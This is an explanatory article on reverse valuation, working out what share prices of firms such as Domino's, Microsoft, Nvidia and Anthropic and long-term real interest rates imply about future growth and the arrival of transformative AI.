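# Price-implied expectations: working out what share prices and interest rates assume about the future, including the arrival of transformative AI

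## How do you work out what a share price assumes?

Price-implied expectations are the future results that would make an asset's current price fair, given the return that investors require. In an ordinary valuation, an analyst forecasts a company's cash flows and converts them to their value today to estimate what the company is worth. To find price-implied expectations, the analyst instead starts with the market price, works out what forecast would justify it, and then judges whether that forecast is plausible. Investors developed this method for shares. Others have since applied the same reasoning to chipmakers' valuations and long-term interest rates to work out what they imply about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

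Alfred Rappaport, an emeritus professor at Northwestern University, and Michael Mauboussin, now a researcher at Morgan Stanley Investment Management, turned the idea into a step-by-step procedure in *Expectations Investing* (2001). They argued that superior returns come from changes in expectations. Today's price already reflects the performance that investors expect, so a company can grow quickly and still be a poor investment if its buyers paid a price that assumed even faster growth.

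They also rejected the investment industry's usual shorthand, the price-earnings multiple (share price divided by yearly profit per share). A multiple of 30 may reflect fast growth, a low required return or one bad year of profit, and you can't tell which from the multiple alone. On the book's website, Expectations Investing, they add that valuing a share this way is circular because, with earnings already known, choosing the "appropriate" multiple amounts to choosing the price.

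The 2021 edition kept the procedure but replaced much of the material around it. According to Expectations Investing's *Chapter Summaries*, the main case is now Domino's Pizza instead of the computer maker Gateway, and a new chapter describes eight situations in which expectations may need revising, such as a change of management or a lawsuit. CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2022) also notes that the edition pays more attention to disruption and to companies built on user platforms.

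The procedure has three steps. Investors first work out what expectations the price implies. They then look for likely revisions to those expectations. To do this, they trace how a change in sales, costs or investment would alter the company's cash flow, and study its competitive position to judge how probable the change is. Finally, they compare the price with a probability-weighted average of the possible values and decide whether to buy, sell or hold.

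### From cash flows to a price

A future payment is worth less the later it arrives and the riskier it is. The discount rate accounts for both, because it is the yearly return investors could earn elsewhere for bearing the same risk. At a discount rate r, a payment C due in t years has a present value of C ÷ (1 + r)^t. At 5%, $100 due in one year is worth $95.24 now, and $100 due in ten years is worth $61.39.

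A discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation adds up the present values of all the free cash flow a company will ever produce. Free cash flow is operating profit after tax, minus the new investment the company needs to grow. Analysts forecast it year by year up to some horizon, then replace all the remaining years with one lump sum, the terminal value, which is usually worth more than all the forecast years combined. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Competitive Advantage Period*, a Morgan Stanley Investment Management report, put the terminal value at 70% or more of a firm's value in models that forecast ten years or less.

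This method is worth using only if prices carry information but are wrong often enough to be worth checking. Under the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect the available information, which makes them hard to beat. According to a supplement to Rappaport and Mauboussin's (2001) book, informed investors compete to exploit what they know, so prices adjust quickly and then move only on fresh news. If the hypothesis held perfectly, the first step of the method would give the best available forecast and the other two would be unnecessary. In a separate report, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) argue that a perfectly efficient market is as impossible as a perfectly efficient machine.

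### The Domino's Pizza case

Expectations Investing's *Online Tutorial #8* works through the book's main example, Domino's in September 2020, when the shares cost $418. It projects sales growth of 7% a year, an operating margin of 17.5% and a cash tax rate of 16.5%. With a single forecast year, the calculation is as follows.

| Line | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, 2020 | $3.619bn × 1.07 | $3.872bn |
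| Operating profit | 17.5% of sales | $678m |
| Cash taxes | 16.5% of operating profit | $112m |
| After-tax profit | $678m − $112m | $566m |
| New investment | about 25% of the added sales | $63m |
| Free cash flow | $566m − $63m | $503m |
| Present value of free cash flow | $503m ÷ 1.0535 | $0.48bn |
| Terminal value | $566m × 1.016 ÷ (0.0535 − 0.016) | $15.33bn |
| Present value of terminal value | $15.33bn ÷ 1.0535 | $14.55bn |
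| Value of the business | $0.48bn + $14.55bn | $15.03bn |
| Net debt | $4.17bn debt − $0.39bn cash | $3.78bn |
| Value of the shares | $15.03bn − $3.78bn | $11.25bn |
| Value per share | $11.25bn ÷ 39.4m shares | about $285 |

The 5.35% in the table is the discount rate, also called the company's cost of capital. A companion tutorial from Expectations Investing calculates it from market prices. Shareholders require 5.75%, which is the yield on ten-year US Treasury notes at the time (0.65%) plus a 5.1% premium for the risk of holding shares. Lenders require 3.8% after tax relief. Debt supplied about a fifth of the company's capital and shareholders the rest, so the weighted average is roughly 5.35%. The 1.6% in the table is expected inflation. In the terminal value formula, after-tax profit rises only with inflation, for ever.

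One year of growth gives a value of $285, well below the market price, so buyers must have been paying for more than that. The next step is to add a second forecast year at 7%, start the terminal value a year later, and repeat. Each added year raises the value because the assumed growth is very profitable. An extra dollar of sales takes about 25 cents of investment and brings in nearly 15 cents of after-tax profit every year. With the eighth year, 2027, the value reaches $418. The market-implied forecast period, which is the number of years of value-creating growth needed to justify the price, is therefore eight years.

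The calculation turns the share price into a forecast that someone who knows the pizza business can assess and dispute. A buyer who paid $418 and required a 5.35% return was in effect paying for sales of $6.2 billion in 2027, up 72% on 2019, with no fall in margin.

### One price, many forecasts

The eight-year figure depends on the other inputs, which are themselves estimates. Changing one input at a time in the tutorial's calculation, which the tutorial itself does not do, gives these periods for the same $418.

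| Change to the inputs | Implied forecast period |
|---|---|
| None | 8 years |
| Sales grow 10% a year | 5 years |
| Sales grow 5% a year | 14 years |
| Operating margin of 20% | 5 years |
| Discount rate of 6.35% | 16 years |
| Terminal profit does not rise with inflation | 15 years |

Raising the discount rate by one percentage point doubles the number of years of growth needed to justify the share price. At 6.35%, eight years of growth justify only $304 a share, and even fifteen years leave the value below the price. The Treasury yield was very low, at 0.65%, and a one-point rise in it would have raised the discount rate by almost as much, even if investors' expectations for the pizza business had not changed.

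The last row of the table matters just as much and is easier to overlook. *Competitive Advantage Period “CAP”* (Mauboussin and Johnson, 1997) used an older version of the method, which divides final after-tax profit by the discount rate and assumes no growth after that. Both versions describe a company that has stopped creating value through growth, and an analyst could defend either, but their answers differ by seven years.

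Many combinations of assumptions can fit the same share price. Mauboussin and Johnson showed this for the cereal maker Kellogg, whose shares then cost about $70. At a discount rate of 11%, the price fitted cash flow growth of roughly 10% for 15 years, but also faster growth for 10 years or slower growth for 20. In practice, Mauboussin and his co-authors fix every input except the duration. They take growth and margins from analysts' consensus forecasts and the discount rate from market data, then lengthen the forecast until the calculated value equals the price. This gives a single implied period, but only because the other inputs are fixed by convention, and any error in those inputs distorts it. Mauboussin and Johnson conceded that the method is circular, since the implied period must lengthen if a share rises while forecasts and risk stay the same. They defended it as a way to compare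 expectations between companies in an industry or for one company over time. A consistent error does less harm in such comparisons.

The word "expectations" can mislead, because the investors who set a price may never have held the forecast that justifies it. The finance academics Ben-David and Chinco found that price-earnings ratios based on the past twelve months account for 91% of the variation in analysts' price targets. On their account, analysts look at how the market priced a similar company last year and do not compute a present value. If most traders work like that, Domino's could have traded at $418 in 2020 without any investor expecting eight years of 7% growth. The calculation is still useful, because a buyer at that price needs that growth, or some equivalent, to earn the required return. But the price alone is weak evidence that anyone expects it.

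### Microsoft and the fade rate

The calculation assumes that Domino's profit stops outgrowing inflation as soon as the forecast period ends. Real companies rarely lose an advantage that suddenly, so Mauboussin and Callahan use a fade rate, which is the fraction of a company's excess return that competition removes each year. Excess return is the company's return on new investment minus its cost of capital.

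Their illustration is a company with after-tax profit of $102.50 in the coming year, a 7% cost of capital and long-term growth of 2.5%. Suppose first that it has no lasting advantage, so that new investment earns just 7%. Growth then costs as much as it is worth, and the terminal value is simply $102.50 ÷ 0.07, or $1,464. Now suppose that new investment earns 15% for ever. To grow 2.5% the company reinvests a sixth of its profit, which leaves $85.40 of free cash flow, and $85.40 ÷ (0.07 − 0.025) gives $1,898. Between those extremes the fade rate f decides how much of the $434 difference survives. With k for the cost of capital and g for growth, the surviving share is

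(1 − f)(k − g) ÷ [1 + k − (1 − f)(1 + g)].

At a fade rate of 0.20 this comes to about 14%, and the terminal value is $1,527. Mauboussin and Callahan estimate 0.20 as the average rate from the returns of US companies between 1970 and 2024, with sectors ranging from about 0.10 to 0.30. Fading at 0.20 has roughly the same effect on value as keeping the full advantage for five more years and then losing all of it. An advantage that fades at this average rate adds only 4% to the terminal value, while a permanent one adds 30%, so an analyst who assumes permanence without saying so can justify a much higher price.

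They then apply the method to Microsoft, which traded at about $370 a share on March 31, 2026. They use consensus forecasts for the first few years, then assume after-tax profit grows 11% a year, with a discount rate of 9.1% and a fade rate of 0.20. The estimated value per share is $200 if the forecast covers only the rest of the current financial year, $297 if it runs to 2037, and $370 if it runs to 2043. The share price therefore implies a forecast period of 17 to 18 years.

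In the model, Microsoft's yearly sales reach $2.1 trillion by the end of that period, up from $282 billion in 2025. Growth of 11% would put the company in the top fifth of businesses with comparable sales, so the forecast is demanding by the base rate, meaning what similar companies have achieved in the past. Even after so many years of explicitly forecast growth, the terminal value still makes up three quarters of the value of the business. The estimated number of years is also imprecise, because each extra year at the far end adds little value. A share price of $332, a tenth lower, would have implied 14 to 15 years. Mauboussin and Callahan say most growing or mature companies fall between 5 and 20 years.

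Mauboussin and Johnson calculated an implied period for Microsoft of eight to ten years when it went public in 1986, and 17 to 20 years by the start of 1997. The 1986 figure turned out to be far too cautious. Microsoft's results beat the forecasts by so much that about three years of them were enough to justify the 1986 price. The 1997 and 2026 figures are almost the same, but the authors changed the terminal value formula in between, so the similarity is weak evidence that expectations were alike.

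### Do implied expectations predict returns?

If share prices are sometimes too high because investors expect too much, shares priced for more future success should do worse on average. Mauboussin and Callahan tested this in *Opportunities and Expectations* (2026), using a simpler measure than the implied forecast period. They split a share price into two parts. The first is what the shares would be worth if the company's profit continued at its present level. The second is the rest of the price, which buyers pay for value the company has yet to create. For example, a company with an after-tax profit of $100 and a cost of capital of 8% is worth $1,250 if that profit continues. Subtracting $250 of net debt leaves $1,000 for the shares. If the market values the shares at $1,500, a third of the price is for value the company has yet to create.

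For the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest US companies, that share averaged 35% between 1961 and 2025. Shareholders earned more over the following ten years when it was low. They earned 11.6% a year when it was in its lowest quarter, enough to roughly triple their money over the decade, compared with 7.6% a year when it was in its highest quarter, enough to roughly double it.

The relationship is loose, though. The correlation between the measure and later returns is −0.26, so the measure accounts for about 7% of their variation, and the correlation is weaker over one and five years. The two middle quarters returned 11.2% on average, close to the best quarter, so nearly all of the relationship comes from the years when shares were most expensive. The chart also contains fewer independent cases than it appears to, because ten-year periods that start a year apart share nine years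 of returns, and only about six separate decades fit into the record. Mauboussin and Callahan themselves call the measure a poor tool for timing except at extremes.

Among individual US companies worth at least $1 billion, from 1990 to 2024, the fifth whose prices assumed the least future value creation had a median return of 8.7% a year over the next five years, against 5.0% for the fifth whose prices assumed the most. The half with lower expectations beat the other half in about 90% of starting years, by an average of 2.6 percentage points a year. The pattern is uneven here too, since the second-lowest fifth did best.

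Other research is a reason to be cautious about the size of the effect. Javier Estrada, a finance professor at IESE Business School, had reported a much stronger link for the market as a whole, using data back to 1872, but Mauboussin and Callahan could not replicate it. They also cite earlier tests of a similar measure for single companies, whose results were very sensitive to the inputs. Some shares are cheap relative to current profit because they are risky, and their higher later returns may be payment for that risk, so a return gap alone does not show that investors had been too hopeful.

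Two examples from the same report show that the measure is a poor guide to how a single company's shares will perform. In 1999, 85% of Microsoft's share price rested on future value creation. After the dot-com crash, the shares stayed roughly flat for a decade while sales and profits kept growing. For Amazon in the late 1990s, the figure was above 100% because the company was losing money and had almost no steady-state value. Its sales, profits and share price later grew rapidly.

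The method used for Domino's also works badly for start-ups such as the young Amazon. Much of what a start-up owns is real options, which give it the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later if it then looks worthwhile. Its managers can expand if a product catches on and stop if it fails. A single cash-flow forecast leaves out the value of that choice, so an analyst who uses only a DCF will overestimate the growth investors expect, because investors paid part of the price for flexibility. CFA Institute warns of this error when a business faces great uncertainty. Rappaport and Mauboussin recommend adding a real-options analysis for start-ups, and use the e-commerce company Shopify as their example. Mauboussin and Callahan suggest the same for companies that have yet to establish a product and for those in decline, which together make up about a quarter of their sample of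 US companies since 1971.

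## Is the future built into AI companies' share prices plausible?

Once investors know what forecast a share price requires, they can judge how likely that forecast is. They usually start with base rates, checking how often companies of similar size have grown as fast as the price implies. They then consider who could take the company's customers or force down its prices. Finally, they compare the market price with the company's expected value, which is the average of its value in several scenarios, weighted by the probability of each.

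This test is hard to apply to AI companies because some have grown faster than almost any company before them, and one AI company's revenue is often another's cost. A forecast for Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI, is therefore also a forecast about its customers and their customers.

### From Nvidia's share price to AI software

In *The market plausibly expects AI software to create trillions of dollars*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Todd (2024) asked how far Nvidia's profit would have to rise to justify its market value in May 2024. He estimated that, with margins unchanged, Nvidia would need AI chip sales of about $180 billion a year, growing to about $200 billion by 2027. He then calculated how much the users of those chips would have to earn.

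| Step | Assumption | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip sales | Nvidia's share price is fair | $200bn |
| Cost of running the chips | Other hardware and electricity add 80% | $360bn |
| AI software revenue, no profit | Labour adds at least 40% | about $500bn |
| AI software revenue, normal profit | Ordinary profit margins | about $800bn |
| Value to customers | The most they would be willing to pay | several trillion dollars |

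An AI chip lasts only a few years, and its owner has to recover its cost in that time. Todd therefore reckoned that software revenue had to reach this level before 2028.

Commenters on the forum objected that the share price is consistent with this chain but does not imply it. The same price could reflect $180 billion of chip sales in 2027 or slower growth that reaches that level in 2035. They also disliked the last row because it relies on the most that customers would pay, which economists rarely calculate, and because this turns hundreds of billions of dollars into trillions. Todd accepted that other scenarios fitted the price, but he thought Nvidia's very high margin was more likely to fall than to rise, and a lower margin would require even larger chip sales to justify the same price.

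Chip sales have since far exceeded his estimate, and the fall in margin has not happened. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the three months to October 25, 2026, a yearly rate of $430 billion, at a gross margin of about 75%. In March, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he expected at least $1 trillion of revenue from the company's newest chips through 2027.

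Software revenue is further behind. In *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (2026), Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, put yearly revenue from AI products and services at about $250 billion. Based on Todd's ratios and Nvidia's current sales, that revenue would need to be about $1.1 trillion just to avoid losses. The comparison is harsh because most of the chips are new and have years left to earn back their cost. Still, Nvidia's ability to sell the chips is now less in doubt than its customers' ability to keep paying for them.

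Converting dollars into numbers of chips adds more uncertainty. In 2025, analysts expected Nvidia's 2027 sales to be about $250 billion. If 92% of that came from AI chips at $18,000 each, and Nvidia had 80% of the market, the world would buy about 16 million chips that year. The range is much wider for years beyond the analysts' forecasts. In a reverse DCF from 2025 (a DCF solved backwards from the price), Nvidia's market value was compatible with world production of 15 million to 250 million chips in 2030, and of 30 million to 30 billion in 2035. At the low end, Nvidia keeps its near-monopoly and its high prices. At the high end, competitors catch up and prices collapse, but the market grows so large that Nvidia still makes very large profits.

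The near-term part of that estimate was too low. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter. Together with revenue from the last two reported quarters, that makes $342 billion in nine months.

### How much would Nvidia have to sell?

Damodaran has a shorter method, which stops at the company's own revenue. In *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, a set of slides from November 2025, he asks what revenue would justify a market value V if the company had already settled into steady growth. The calculation amounts to

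revenue = V × (k − g) ÷ [(1 + g) × m × (1 − g ÷ ROE)],

where k is the return that shareholders require, g is long-term growth, m is the net profit margin and ROE is the return on equity, or profit divided by the money shareholders have put in. The last bracket is the share of profit left after paying for growth.

Nvidia had recently reached a market value of $5 trillion. With k at 9%, g at 4%, a 53% margin and a 64% return on equity, its break-even revenue is $483 billion. If Nvidia needs five years to reach break-even, the required revenue is higher, because shareholders want a 9% return each year while they wait. If cash payouts provide 2% a year, the share price must rise by 7% a year. The company must then be worth $7 trillion after five years, which requires $678 billion of revenue.

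Damodaran tests whether such revenue is possible, plausible and probable. When Nvidia's market value had slipped to $4.3 trillion, he calculated that the company needed revenue of about $590 billion by 2030, or growth of 26% a year, to justify that value. He judged this possible and plausible but not probable, because rivals and Nvidia's own customers would put pressure on its growth and margins.

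A year later, the required revenue looks much easier to reach. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was $115.8 billion, or $463 billion at a yearly rate, and growth of 10% a year from there would bring it to $678 billion by late 2030. The profit margin is the weaker assumption. Nvidia now keeps 56 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, and halving the margin in Damodaran's formula doubles the revenue required.

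### Anthropic at $1.4 trillion

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a much shorter record than Nvidia, so the choice of base rate matters more. To find a base rate for assessing a forecast by Anthropic's rival OpenAI, Mauboussin's team at Morgan Stanley (2026) collected nearly 18,900 observations of later growth at US companies with $2 billion to $5 billion of sales. OpenAI forecast that its sales would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year, according to iTiger's *Oracle's Guidance Exceeds Expectations*. The base rate is only a starting estimate, and each new result should revise it. If one company in a thousand grows that fast, and a strong first year is 20 times as likely for such a company as for the others, then a strong first year raises the probability that a company is one of them from 0.1% to about 2%.

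Anthropic's results require a large revision of this kind. Winsome Marketing's *OpenAI Set to Jump from $13B to $100B* cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that only seven US companies in fifty years grew from $10 billion to $100 billion of yearly revenue within a decade. Anthropic had sales of $7 billion in the twelve months before November 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it sold about $17 billion, a yearly rate of nearly $70 billion. An investor who relied only on the historical record would have ruled out such fast growth. The record is more useful for judging whether a company can grow to $1 trillion of yearly sales, because none has yet done so.

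Two valuations from October 2026 look about ten years ahead and reach very different results. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) describes a reverse DCF by the research firm New Constructs, which started from the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic was reportedly seeking in its initial public offering (IPO). To justify that valuation with an after-tax operating margin of 10%, Anthropic would need $3.6 trillion of revenue in 2035, about 1.4 times the current combined revenue of seven of the largest US technology companies. Its profit would be $358 billion, twice what Nvidia earned in the year before the report.

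The other valuation, by Damodaran, puts Anthropic at $1.48 trillion, according to *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界. It assumes revenue near $1 trillion in 2036, a pre-tax operating margin of 27.5% and a discount rate of 9.74%. Much of the gap between the two valuations comes from the margin. At Damodaran's margin and a tax rate of 25%, earning New Constructs' $358 billion of profit would take about $1.7 trillion of revenue, less than half of New Constructs' own revenue figure.

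So the case for the price depends heavily on whether Anthropic can earn a software company's margins despite competition. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, found evidence on both sides. Computing costs had fallen from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%, and 1,900 customers were each spending over $1 million a year. But growth slowed in the third quarter as OpenAI gained market share, computing capacity ran short and some businesses switched to cheaper open-source models. Five customers accounted for a quarter of revenue. New Constructs argues that open-source models will keep developers like Anthropic from ever earning good profits, but one quarter's slowdown isn't enough evidence for that.

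New Constructs' scenarios for Anthropic illustrate how expected value works. The lowest case, with growth slowing to 20% a year from 2028, values the company at $144 billion. A middle case, with 36% growth, gives $1.1 trillion, and the next case up gives $2 trillion. If the three cases are equally likely, the expected value is $1.08 trillion. According to *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026), Anthropic was targeting as much as $1.4 trillion by November 10. To justify that price while keeping the middle case at one third, a buyer must give the $2 trillion case a probability of about 50% and the lowest case only 16%. Adding a still better scenario would make the price easier to justify, and the method has no rule for when to stop adding them.

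A buyer's long-run return also depends on next year's revenue. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates the return over ten years from buying Anthropic at $2 trillion, assuming that after next year its revenue grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. If next year's revenue is about $82 billion, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than a US Treasury yields. If it is $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9% a year. Both revenue estimates come from extending trends in the same few quarters of accounts.

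Phalippou, who studies private-equity valuation, thinks the exercise is futile for a company like this. He argues that even flawless mathematics matters far less than inputs that nobody knows. That is a good reason to distrust a valuation as precise as $1.48 trillion. It is a weaker objection to working backwards from the price, because a buyer at $1.4 trillion, like the buyer of Domino's, still needs some forecast like this to come true.

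### Can every AI company's forecast come true?

Forecasts can be plausible for each company but implausible for all of them together. Damodaran calls this the big market delusion. Investors in each company assume that company will win a large share of a huge market, and the assumed market shares add up to more than the whole market. In November 2025 he put the combined value of businesses built on large language models at $1.5 trillion or more, and their revenue at less than $100 billion. He expected one or two winners, but thought the combined value was too high.

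Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, report that Callum Williams of *The Economist* compared several independent estimates, including theirs, of what the AI industry as a whole must earn to justify its spending. The estimates all fall between $2.4 trillion and $3.0 trillion a year in additional AI revenue by 2030, five to six times what Bernstein and Cummings count as present revenue. Their count is about twice Damodaran's $250 billion, probably because it covers more than sales of finished AI products. They believe the profits will come, but too late to justify the investments being made now.

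Damodaran's November post explains why AI companies would not all benefit equally if AI succeeds. Suppliers such as Nvidia sell chips and equipment to builders such as Microsoft and Amazon, which put up data centres and lease them to product firms such as Anthropic. The product firms have to earn the money from customers. If computing gets cheaper, suppliers lose revenue and product firms save on their largest cost. Accounting rules also mean that a building boom raises the combined profit of suppliers and builders before any customer pays for AI, because a supplier records the full sale at once while the builder spreads the cost over the life of the equipment.

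Shares rose on the day after the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, but on November 5, while Damodaran was working on these questions, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by more than 5% and the S&P 500 by about 4%. Damodaran thinks the election results triggered the fall, and suggests that investors may be starting to treat suppliers, builders and product firms differently. An election can change the outlook for AI profits, but it provides no new information about what AI systems can do, so a fall like this is poor evidence that investors have changed their minds about when transformative AI will arrive.

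*从故事到估值*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), ties the sector's value more directly to a date. It treats the large builders and the model developers as one business and divides its life into three stages. First the business pays for its data centres. Then it waits, spending enough to replace old chips while revenue is still small. Finally demand takes off, and revenue jumps to a fixed share of world GDP, then grows with the economy. Given a market value, a waiting time and a level of profitability, one can solve the model for that share.

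At the time, investors valued this combined business at about $5.5 trillion. The article finds that this price requires both revenue on the scale of the electricity industry, about 3% of world GDP, and profitability like that of software, a combination that hardly any industry has achieved. If AI managed both, the business would be worth roughly twice that price. If the market stayed much smaller, or AI were only as profitable as utilities, the business would lose much of its value and might be worth nothing. If the only possible outcomes were twice the price or nothing, investors who saw a 50% chance of full success would pay about $5.5 trillion.

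Shortening the chips' life from four years to a little over three removes about 70% of the value in the article's neutral scenario. Each year of delay to the boom subtracts $0.3 trillion to $0.8 trillion, and each additional percentage point of world GDP in revenue adds $0.9 trillion to $4.0 trillion. If the two low figures belong together, and the two high ones do too, a year's delay removes as much value as losing revenue worth a fifth to a third of a percentage point of GDP. Revenue of 3% of GDP from 2030 would then justify about the same price as 3.6% to 4% from 2033. We can therefore infer the boom's date from the price only if we already know how large and profitable the AI market will be.

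### Why are share prices an ambiguous gauge of transformative AI?

Todd concluded from his figures that investors in 2024 did not expect AI to automate most of the economy, because they would then have paid far more for Nvidia. But a share price is an average over scenarios. Suppose a share is worth $100 if AI becomes an ordinary market and $1,000 if it automates most work. Investors who give automation a 10% chance will pay 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000, or $190. Investors who are confident of moderate growth that makes the share worth $190 will pay the same, and so will those who see a 1% chance that it is worth $9,100 and a 99% chance that it is worth $100. We can't tell from the price alone which of these views investors hold, although the views differ greatly on transformative AI.

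The $1,000 is itself doubtful, because the gains may go to someone other than the shareholders. *Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay written when Nvidia was worth $2.5 trillion, argues that the company would be worthless once AI could design chips, while a manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC might still be needed. That probably goes too far, since Nvidia would keep its supply contracts and existing customers for a while. But investors who pay a high price for Nvidia may partly be betting that AI won't become able to design chips.

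The same essay compares three AI developers. Investors then valued OpenAI at $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion and Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence, at $32 billion. If all three were about equally likely to build superintelligence, the differences in valuation must come from ordinary business prospects, such as OpenAI's large consumer audience. Anthropic's valuation later rose towards $1.4 trillion, which is consistent with this explanation because its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times that of a year earlier.

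AI could transform the economy while its developers earn modest returns. Customers may keep most of the gains. In Todd's calculation, they receive several trillion dollars of value and pay $800 billion for it. Strong competition between developers would lower that payment further, and governments could tax the profits or take over the companies.

Faster economic growth also raises future profits, which pushes a share price up, but it tends to raise the discount rate too, which pushes the price down. The next section explains why the discount rate rises. In Damodaran's formula, raising the required return from 9% to 10% increases Nvidia's break-even revenue at a $5 trillion valuation from $483 billion to $580 billion. If long-term growth also rises from 4% to 5%, the figure falls back to $487 billion. An investor who expected the whole economy to speed up might therefore see no reason to pay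 more for the share. Required returns have been rising. Damodaran (2026) estimates in *Stock Prices, Earnings and Cashflows* that the expected return on US shares rose from 8.41% to 8.99% in the first nine months of 2026, while the ten-year Treasury yield rose from 4.18% to 5.29%.

AI could also cause human extinction, which would make shares worthless. In the earlier example, a share is worth $100 without transformative AI and $1,000 if transformative AI arrives and brings profit. If investors think transformative AI is nine times as likely to end in extinction as in profit, the share's expected value with transformative AI is 0.1 × $1,000, or $100, the same as without it. The share therefore trades at $100 however likely they think transformative AI is.

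Todd replies that AI companies' share prices are still a more direct guide than interest rates to the quantities people want to know. Nvidia's share price depends on how many AI chips the world will buy and at what profit, whereas bond yields also move with inflation and government borrowing. He is right about the size of the AI industry over the next few years, and the forecast can soon be checked against Nvidia's quarterly results. Share prices have less of an advantage for questions about the transformation of the whole economy, because shareholders then have to guess which companies will keep the profits, while lenders to the US government don't.

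## Why would the prospect of transformative AI change interest rates?

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If a bond yields 5% a year and its buyers expect prices to rise 2% a year, the real rate is about 3%, which is how fast they expect their purchasing power to grow. Some governments sell inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure the real rate almost directly. The US Treasury has issued them since 1997.

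In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that long-term real interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether they expected it to raise world economic growth above 30% a year or to cause human extinction. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in ten years, or if they expect to die before they can spend their savings. When fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

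The first case depends on consumption smoothing, people's preference for keeping their spending steady over time. An extra $1,000 matters more to someone living on $50,000 a year than it will once they live on $500,000, so anyone who expects such a rise would rather spend the money now.

A short formula covers both cases:

r = ρ + γg + δ.

Here r is the real rate that makes people just willing to lend, and ρ is their impatience, the extra return they want merely for waiting. Their consumption grows at rate g, and γ measures how much they dislike uneven consumption. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them, and if γ is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter. The yearly risk of death is δ, and lenders who may not live to collect want a higher return. Chow and colleagues include this risk in ρ, but the calculation is the same.

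With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. In the data that Chow and colleagues examined, real rates never rose above 5%. However, the 31% assumes that everyone is certain the boom is coming, and the rate would be much lower if they were uncertain.

### How much would a 10% chance add?

The following example uses the same theory as Chow and colleagues but is not from their paper. An inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment of $100, in today's money, after 30 years costs about $41 at a yield of 3.0%. If investors come to see a 10% chance that humanity will die out before then, they will pay a tenth less, or about $37, because the payment would be worthless to them if that happened. At that price the bond yields about 3.4%.

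For a probability p, the yield rises by −ln(1 − p) ÷ 30. A boom has almost the same effect. If growth jumps to 30% after ten years, people 30 years from now will consume more than a hundred times what they otherwise would, so an extra $100 will mean almost nothing to them.

| Probability | Added by extinction | Added by a boom | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 points | 0.35 points | about 3.4% |
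| 20% | 0.74 points | 0.74 points | about 3.7% |
| 50% | 2.3 points | 2.3 points | about 5.3% |
| 90% | 7.7 points | 7.6 points | about 10.6% |

If everyone were certain of a boom, the yield would rise to about 21.7%. Most of that increase would come only once investors were nearly sure, because until then they would buy bonds mainly to have money if the boom didn't happen. Putting the average growth forecast into the formula therefore overstates the yield. With a 10% chance of a boom, expected growth averages 3.9% a year over the 30 years, and the formula would give a yield of 4.9%, when the correct figure is 3.35%.

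These increases are small compared with ordinary movements in bond yields. The US 30-year real yield rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% at the end of that year, a larger rise than a one-in-three chance of transformative AI would produce. The effect is larger if the danger is closer. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years adds 1.05 percentage points to a ten-year yield.

The table also shows why we could not infer from a high yield which kind of transformation investors expected. Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) makes this point more generally. An extra dollar is worth nothing whether AI causes extinction (their "doom") or growth so fast that it ends scarcity (their "bliss"), so the two have the same effect on asset prices.

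### Does expected growth raise real rates?

Several studies of historical data have found that the link between growth and real interest rates is weak or even negative. A revised version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) lists five such studies, including Borio and colleagues (2017) and Lunsford and West (2019). If those results are right, the formula leaves out too much to be useful for forecasting AI.

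In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) attribute earlier findings to poor measurement of real interest rates. Most earlier researchers took the yields on ordinary bonds and subtracted expected inflation, which they extrapolated from past inflation. In September 2023, that method would have used the current US inflation rate of 3.7% as the forecast for the coming year, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Yields on very old bonds also include compensation for the risk that the government would not repay, which is probably why one long historical series shows real rates rising sharply during the Napoleonic wars.

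The time horizon matters too. When a central bank raises interest rates, growth slows for a year or two, so high real rates go with low growth over short periods. Chow and colleagues therefore use long-term real rates, which they expect to be high when growth is high.

In the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But the data go back only to 1985 at the earliest, and the periods overlap, so there are few independent cases.

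A larger test used long-term forecasts that the survey firm Consensus Economics collects from professional forecasters in 89 countries to estimate how many percentage points the ten-year real rate rises when forecasters expect annual growth to be one percentage point higher. The ranges below cover forecasts of GDP and of consumption.

| What they compared | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation |
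|---|---|---|
| Levels of rates and growth forecasts | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.23 to 0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.33 |
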